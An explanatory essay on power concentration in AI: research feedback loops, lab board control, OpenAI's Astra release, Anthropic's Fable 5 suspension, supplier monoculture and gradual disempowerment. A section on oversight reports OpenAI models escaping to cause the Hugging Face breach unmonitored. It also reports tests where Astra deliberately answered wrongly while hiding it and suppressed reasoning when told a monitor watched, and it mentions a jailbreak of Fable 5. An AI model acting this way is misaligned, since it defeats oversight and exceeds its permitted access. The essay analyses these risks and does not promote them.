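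The loop weakens if AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, so the team works 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit as its model Claude wrote more and more code and human review became the constraint. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, applies the same reasoning to research as a whole, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

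Compute can also limit the loop, since AI may suggest more experiments than a developer has chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They therefore think that AI is likely to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls when it reaches something AI can't yet improve.

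### When a lead compounds

A simple model shows when a feedback loop turns a small lead into a large one. Let A be a developer's capability, measured so that a higher number is better, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = gA^k

where g sets the pace and k is how strongly present capability affects further progress. If k = 1, every developer grows at the same percentage rate g, and a twofold lead stays twofold. If k = 2, the percentage rate is gA, so a developer with twice the capability grows twice as fast. The solution is then

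A(t) = A₀/(1 − gA₀t)

where A₀ is the starting value. With g = 0.1, a leader that starts at 2 reaches 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 after four periods, while a follower that starts at 1 reaches 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67. If k is below 1, progress gets harder as capability rises, and the lead shrinks.

| k | Leader after four periods | Follower after four periods | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 1.44 | 1.8-fold |
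| 1 | 2.98 | 1.49 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6-fold |

With k = 2, the leader's capability would become infinite after five periods. That is impossible, so the formula can only hold until compute, data or something else runs short.

The model also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers read published research, hire the leader's staff and distil its models. Suppose the follower, whose capability is B, closes a fraction m of the gap in each period by imitation:

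dB/dt = gB² + m(A − B)

Call the lead R = A/B. The leader's percentage growth rate is gA, which equals gBR, and the follower's is gB + m(R − 1). Subtracting one from the other gives

(R − 1)(gB − m)

The lead shrinks as long as m is greater than gB, the rate at which the follower would grow through its own research. With m = 0.2 and the same starting values, the lead falls from 2 to about 1.8, then starts to widen once the follower's capability passes 2. After four periods, the leader is at 10 and the follower at 4.7, so the lead is a little over twofold, compared with sixfold without imitation. But if research keeps accelerating, a constant rate of imitation eventually can't stop the lead from widening.

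The leading developers were still close together in March 2026. Stanford University's AI institute reported that 22 points separated first from fourth place on Arena, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one (Stanford HAI, 2026). With that gap, voters should prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%.

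These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. A developer that keeps its best model for internal research can widen its lead without appearing to, and rivals can't distil that model because they can't query it.

### How fast automated research is accelerating

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude models then rated how far AI had automated them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The ratings range from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

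In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously (Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale). A weakness of the index is that Anthropic's own models did the rating. It also measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes.

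Anthropic said in September that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR reached a higher figure in November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included models that Anthropic had not released. The models' test scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called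 that number very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look faster. METR therefore gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).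 In terms of the model, Anthropic is trying to keep m low. McCandlish acknowledged that the company also has a commercial reason for secrecy.

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave much larger figures, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. But even if the employees were right, Amdahl's law could explain why the company didn't speed up twelvefold. If AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.9 times as fast.

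Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop could keep accelerating progress without more staff or compute only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is about three-fifths of what the loop would need to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

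A loop of that strength can still speed up progress considerably. If each 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, the total improvement is 1% / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5%. The pace of progress could therefore double, as METR thinks it roughly has at Anthropic, even if the loop cannot sustain itself. The two estimates are compatible, but both are rough, and Cunningham and colleagues published theirs before METR's assessment.

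METR examined only one company, so neither estimate shows that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. OpenAI is working on the same loop and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If all developers accelerate equally, their relative positions needn't change, but a delay of a given length would matter more. At twice the old pace, a developer six months behind lacks what used to be a year's progress.

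### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how such a lead could arise. Once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster than its rivals, and very rapid progress might give one country extreme dominance over all others. The paper considers AI that also surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

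Even a sixfold lead on some measure of AI capability might not be decisive. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which affect the rest of the economy. A model could improve rapidly at making AI training more efficient but much more slowly at running a factory or planning a military campaign.

The leader would also have to convert its software into physical power before its rivals caught up. A six-month lead is of little use for a weapon that takes two years to build. Countries with nuclear weapons could threaten to retaliate against a country with much better AI, unless that AI could disable their weapons first. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own or controlling eastern Europe.

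A company would face an additional obstacle, because the state where its data centres are located could cut off their power or send in soldiers. The company would need either that state's cooperation or a way to defeat it. Any company or government with a lead would also need its AI systems to carry out its plans reliably.

Hacking could remove some of these obstacles, because an attacker who can take over existing weapons doesn't need factories or years of preparation. Forethought considers this possible for autonomous weapons and military robots. A country that automated its armed forces to keep up with a rival could therefore make that rival's lead in AI more dangerous.

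## Who makes the decisions inside the leading developers

At the leading AI developers, a few people decide what to train, when to release it and who may use its full abilities. Executives make most of these decisions. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can replace them. How far anyone can restrain the executives therefore depends on who controls the board and whether the board learns about a problem in time.

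### Who controls the boards

| Developer | Who elects the directors | What a nonprofit or trust can block |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | A release, through its safety committee |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a majority) and shareholders (the rest) | Nothing directly, but its directors can outvote the others |
| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of its parent company Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes | Nothing |
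| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding about 61% of the votes | Nothing |
| xAI | Its owner SpaceX, where Elon Musk has most of the votes | Nothing |

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later set up a company to raise money from investors. In 2025, its leaders planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When the company restructured that October, the nonprofit held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Almost all of the nonprofit's own directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so they were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI had made its safety and security committee an independent board committee in 2024, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

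The trustees of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, they gain over several years the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

At Meta, Zuckerberg controls the vote with a small part of the shares. Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder's portion of the votes is then

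10s / (10s + 1 − s)

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13.6% of Meta's shares but about 61% of the votes, based on the company's 2025 filing to shareholders, because his shares carry ten votes each. He would keep a majority of the votes until his stake fell to one eleventh of the shares. Alphabet also has shares with ten votes each. Google DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

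Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. xAI dropped that status in 2024, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026. According to regulatory filings from before the purchase, Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes.

A founder with a majority of the votes can delay a profitable product for safety reasons even if other shareholders object. But if the founder makes a dangerous decision, nobody else inside the company has the votes to overrule it.

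### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board has once used its strongest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote, and the dismissal took effect immediately.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, Altman agreed to return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

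The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers. One interpretation is that a formal check fails once it threatens enough people's money. Another is that the directors acted hastily and explained themselves badly, and the staff corrected a mistake. A law firm's review in 2024 gave some support to both interpretations, concluding that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

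A month after the dismissal, OpenAI published rules for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release. The chief executive would appoint the members of a Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a provision under which the group would send its reports to the company's leadership and the board at the same time. Executives would still decide whether to release a model, but they couldn't withhold the group's reports from the board.

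### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied a later version of these rules in 2026 to GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

OpenAI set its own threshold for halting development of a dangerous model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the company would also decide what it had to do before resuming.

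OpenAI can also change which risks its safety framework covers. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026, while Astra was still in testing, that it was rewriting the framework again. Rules written before anyone has seen a dangerous model may well need revision, but a company that can revise its own limits has to follow them only as long as it chooses to.

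OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, so it paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold.

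OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes how OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra and found it much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's verdict was more severe than Irregular's results alone would suggest, which is evidence that companies don't always understate the danger of their own products. However, calling a model uniquely capable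 can also attract customers, and OpenAI still released Astra.

Before the launch, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

Ordinary customers got a model that refuses most requests for offensive hacking. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with plans to expand it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Its tests show how much the level of access matters:

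| Task | Requests completed with ordinary access | Requests completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an attack to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system's defences by attacking it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even Daybreak Blue users could complete only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced hacking. OpenAI alone decides who qualifies for Daybreak Blue, and it can run the model without the restrictions those users face. This gives OpenAI nearly exclusive access to the model's advanced hacking abilities, which could also help someone seeking political power.

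Outsiders could check only parts of this process. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's biological knowledge, and four private companies looked for ways around its safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined features that might help Astra evade monitoring. It ran short of time, could not complete tests in which the model acts on its own, and made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice. OpenAI also kept part of its internal safeguards report secret because the details could help attackers.

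The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI itself designed, ran and reported an evaluation of the model it was deploying. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's tests of Astra's behavior. The hacking results are easier to confirm, because OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who can check whether the attacks work.

Outsiders can't be sure who inside OpenAI assesses catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which did this work, at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

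### When AI systems produce the records

Directors depend on executives for information, and executives depend on the engineers and evaluators below them. Investors, auditors and regulators are even further from the source. Automation could remove many of the people who pass this information along, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

AI agents could take over coding, testing and record-keeping simply because they are cheaper and faster than people, and a company that refuses to use them may fall behind its competitors. The remaining staff would then see less of the work themselves. Suppose a director asks whether any agent left its test environment last month. One AI system searches logs produced by others, and another drafts the answer. If the first misses an escape, the director will get a reassuring report, and the executive who signs it may believe it too. An executive who did want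 to hide something would need far fewer people to cooperate.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If each of n employees who know about an abuse would independently report it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each employee who knows about an abuse has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 98% if 200 employees know and 18% if only ten do. Developers could also train AI agents to report abuse. But copies of one model would not decide independently, so a thousand of them would probably all report it or all stay silent, depending on how the developer had trained them.

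The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 showed that a developer can miss what its own agents are doing. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI investigated and found that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI later admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Monitoring therefore could not have alerted OpenAI's directors to the breach.

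OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more compute. It also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools, and the system alerts people who can stop the work. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. In one test, researchers told Astra to answer questions wrongly on purpose and to hide it. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

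In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. When they added only that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra wrote down much less of it. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. Both tests show that an overseer who relies on the model's written reasoning could miss a lot. OpenAI had told the model to misbehave in both, so they don't measure how often it would do so unprompted.

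Automation could also improve oversight. AI systems can read millions of log entries, which no human auditor could do, and pass the suspicious ones to people. For a while, companies might even hire more staff to supervise the extra work. Directors and regulators would benefit most if they could obtain the original logs and check them with systems the company doesn't control.

Heavy automation would also change a dispute like the one in 2023, because a mass resignation would do less damage to a company whose AI systems do most of the research. The board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing that the company would collapse, provided the new management could take control of the computers. But a chief executive who controlled the computers could ignore the staff and the board. A government could also take over the company more easily.

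### What developers say about their own power

In February 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how power was concentrating in AI, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Gupta reported for Mint that Amodei also saw some randomness in who ends up leading companies that may soon power much of the economy.

Chance may explain why these particular people run the leading developers, but it explains much less about why there are so few developers, because training is expensive and chips are scarce. Founders also secured their control deliberately, by writing the voting rules with their lawyers.

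In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, himself the chief executive of an AI company, ranks AI companies fourth among the actors who might misuse powerful AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they control data centres and frontier models and could influence millions of users. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, can cope with this much power. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. Outsiders would still need a way to check whether companies kept these promises.

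### Customers, staff, investors and courts

Even a founder with a majority of the votes needs investors, employees and customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users preferred. After they protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, but withdrew it again six months later. Customers also can't put pressure on a company over products they don't know about, and they will have less influence if personal agents become as hard to leave as von Thun expects.

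Staff can object to decisions that customers never see. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. A former researcher refused, journalists published the documents, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Since then, two researchers have said publicly that they worry Astra is harder to monitor. Forkast describes their statements as internal dissent.

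Investors' influence can weaken other checks. In 2025, SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. The old structure had capped investors' returns and was supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit.

Courts can order companies to hand over documents and make executives testify under oath, so judges don't have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. Anthropic had downloaded the files in 2021 and 2022 and released several generations of Claude before the settlement.

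## Reactive dangers from dependence on AI and on a few suppliers

A well-run developer with honest executives can still harm the people who depend on it. Its service can fail, or give thousands of customers the same wrong answer. It can run out of money and put its suppliers in financial trouble too. Over time, AI could do so much of a society's work that companies and governments no longer need most people's cooperation.

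### When a supplier fails

Suppose every clinic in a country uses the same AI service, and it is down 1% of the time. All the clinics are then without it for about 88 hours a year. Now suppose the clinics are split equally among three services, each independently down 1% of the time. The chance that all three are down at once is 0.01³, or one in a million, which amounts to about 32 seconds a year.

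| Clinics without service | One supplier | Three independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% of the time | 97.03% |
| A third | Never | 2.94% |
| Two thirds | Never | 0.03% |
| All | 1% | 0.0001% |

The average clinic loses its service 1% of the time in both cases, but concentration makes a total failure 10,000 times as likely. It also eliminates partial failures, so a concentrated system can seem very dependable until it fails completely.

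A failure at every clinic usually does more than three times the damage of a failure at a third of them, because patients can't go to another clinic. If the damage grows with the square of the share affected, the expected damage is 0.01 with one supplier and 0.0034 with three. But a large supplier may be able to afford better engineers and spare equipment. If it were down only 0.3% of the time, its expected damage would be slightly lower than that of the three smaller ones.

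The calculation also assumes that the three suppliers fail independently. If they all rent computers from the same cloud company, and that company is down 0.1% of the time, all three will be down together at least 0.1% of the time, a thousand times the figure in the table. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. These organisations were competitors or unrelated, but they had bought the same product.

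Bales points out that AI could increase the damage from accidents even if it makes fewer errors than the people it replaces. A fault in an AI system that connects many offices can stop work in all of them, whereas a clerk's mistake affects only one.

### The same mistake in many places

A service can also do damage while running normally, if it gives all its customers the same bad advice. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

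Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can make decisions worse on average, even without an unusual shock and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order. Each firm takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list, which comes either from its own recruiters or from an algorithm that both firms can use.

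In an invented example, only one of three candidates is good. Recruiters rank that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm does better, ranking the candidate first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. One of them hires the good candidate unless the algorithm ranks that person last, so they succeed 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the firm that chooses first finds the good candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm chooses from a separate list, which ranks the good candidate above the remaining poor one 70% of the time. Together they succeed 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time.

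Each firm nevertheless does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. The table gives a firm's own chance of hiring the good candidate:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 44% | 42.25% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%.

The loss in this example is small, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models.

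A loss that is small on average can still be severe for the people who bear it. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies "outcome homogenization", in which the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. It measures this by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. For example, if three employers each independently reject half of all applicants, one applicant in eight is rejected by all three. If the actual share is one in four, the ratio is 2. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended on how the researchers adapted the model to each task.

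Buying from different developers helps only if their models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models were more correlated, even when the models came from different companies.

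Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who use these models to screen real CVs. If 20 employers each interviewed a quarter of the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. And monoculture helped the applicants whom the shared model rated highly, because they received several offers and could take the job they wanted most.

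Shared errors also weaken the advantage of asking several advisers. If N forecasters make errors of similar size and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 events whose outcomes were known, and found an average correlation of 0.77. By this formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. With ten copies of the same model, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) arrived at the equivalent of about 1.4 forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the other nine copies added nothing measurable.

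Raghavan has since questioned how much such correlations prove. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, observe that two unrelated students will also fail the same questions if those questions are hard. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, the apparent monoculture among language models shrank greatly, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question would also look hard if all the models shared a blind spot. The method can therefore hide monoculture where it is strongest, and they could not tell whether the shared failures came from hard questions or shared blind spots.

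A patient who gets the same wrong diagnosis from three systems is equally badly off whether the systems share a blind spot or the case was hard. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a differently trained model could correct a shared blind spot, while more suppliers won't help with a question that none of them could answer.

The errors can spread only if people also follow the models' advice. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, by comparing predictions on the same questions before and after ChatGPT's launch. After allowing for forecasts moving towards the truth, he found no significant shift towards the models' answers. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and its forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, though staff in a busy benefits office might have more.

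### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off access to one of the world's most capable AI models. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June, it was ordered to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would cut off every customer to ensure compliance. Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

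The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure because less capable models could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic ran the tests behind this claim itself and had a strong interest in the result. The order gave no details of the government's concern. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* relays a report that the White House restricted Mythos partly because it feared that a group linked to China had gained access to it.

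The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests, so the product is slightly less useful to customers than before.

The suspension did limited damage. Fable 5 was only three days old, and Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available. In Xataka's *Andreas Prins, experto en soberanía digital*, Prins, who works on digital sovereignty at the software company SUSE, said that European organisations had not had time to build the model into critical processes. He thinks the effect would have been far greater three to five months later. He has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, because SUSE sells software that customers can run on their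 own machines.

Dependence on AI is likely to grow. Denmark's government expects AI to free at least 50 million hours of public employees' time a year by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs, according to Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock*. If an AI service disappears, the government can't return the work to people it no longer employs.

A Danish hospital that buys from three American developers is protected against a technical fault at one of them, but not against a US government order that covers all three. Buying from another country, or running an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines, would reduce the risk from such an order, but either might mean accepting a weaker model. Most European businesses still put performance ahead of independence, as the sociologist Francesca Musiani says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.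 That choice can make sense for each business, since each suffers only part of the harm from a failure that hits all of them together.

The harm to hospitals and programmers was reactive, since nothing in the public record suggests that the government or Anthropic wanted power over them. A government that threatened to withdraw a model unless another country made a trade concession would be using the same dependence deliberately.

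### How one firm's losses could spread

AI companies also depend on one another for money. The circular spending between cloud companies and developers is one example, and chip makers have made similar deals. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed data centres that use Nvidia's chips. The next month, Nvidia's competitor AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips and met other targets.

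These deals can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, the developer spends the money on cloud services, and the cloud company spends $6 billion of it on chips, then the chip maker and the cloud company report $16 billion of sales between them, even though no outside customer has paid anything yet. This isn't fraud, and the investment may be a good one if customers turn up later.

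Suppose a developer has promised to pay a cloud company $30 billion a year, but earns only $20 billion from customers and gets the other $10 billion from investors. The cloud company owes its lenders $18 billion a year and spends $6 billion on electricity and staff, so it expects to have $6 billion left. If the investors lose confidence, the developer can pay only $20 billion, and the cloud company is $4 billion short. It cancels its next chip order. The chip maker loses that sale, and if it had invested in the developer, its stake loses value too. The chip maker's share price may then fall, which makes investors more nervous about other developers.

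The cloud company is in danger because it has a few very large customers that all need the same investors to stay optimistic. If it had hundreds of customers, it could absorb the loss of one. The equipment maker Lucent faced a similar danger during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when it lent customers billions of dollars to buy its products. Several of those customers went bankrupt, and Lucent lost the loans and the future orders.

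The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now spend almost all the cash their businesses generate and may need to borrow to keep building, which leaves them less room for error than they had then. If a data centre turns out to be a bad investment, a company that borrowed to build it must still repay the loan, rather than just writing off money it had already earned.

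The best evidence against a chain of failures is that much of that cash comes from advertising, shopping and ordinary software, which don't depend on AI developers' ability to raise money. The four companies could cut their spending sharply and remain profitable. That would protect them, but not the chip makers, builders and smaller cloud companies that had counted on their orders. Growing cloud revenue is weaker evidence that demand is real, because some of it comes from AI developers spending their investors' money.

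Data centres also keep some value when an AI developer renting them fails, because the cloud company that owns them can find another use for them. This works if one developer fails while others are short of chips. If several fail together, the capacity they release pushes rents down just when the cloud company needs new tenants. Richer companies could then buy the equipment cheaply, leaving the industry more concentrated.

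### When institutions no longer need people

AI could also weaken people's position by working well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans it.

They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people something close to what they want, though not automatically. These institutions do so partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and otherwise because the institutions can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee, for instance, because millions of people earn money and want to spend it on coffee.

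If AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike is useless when the employer has machines that can do the job, and a boycott has little effect when the boycotters have little money. Suppose an economy produces 100 units with its workers and would produce 20 without them. The workers can threaten the owners with a loss of 80. If AI doubles output to 200, and 190 of that would continue without the workers, they can threaten a loss of only 10.

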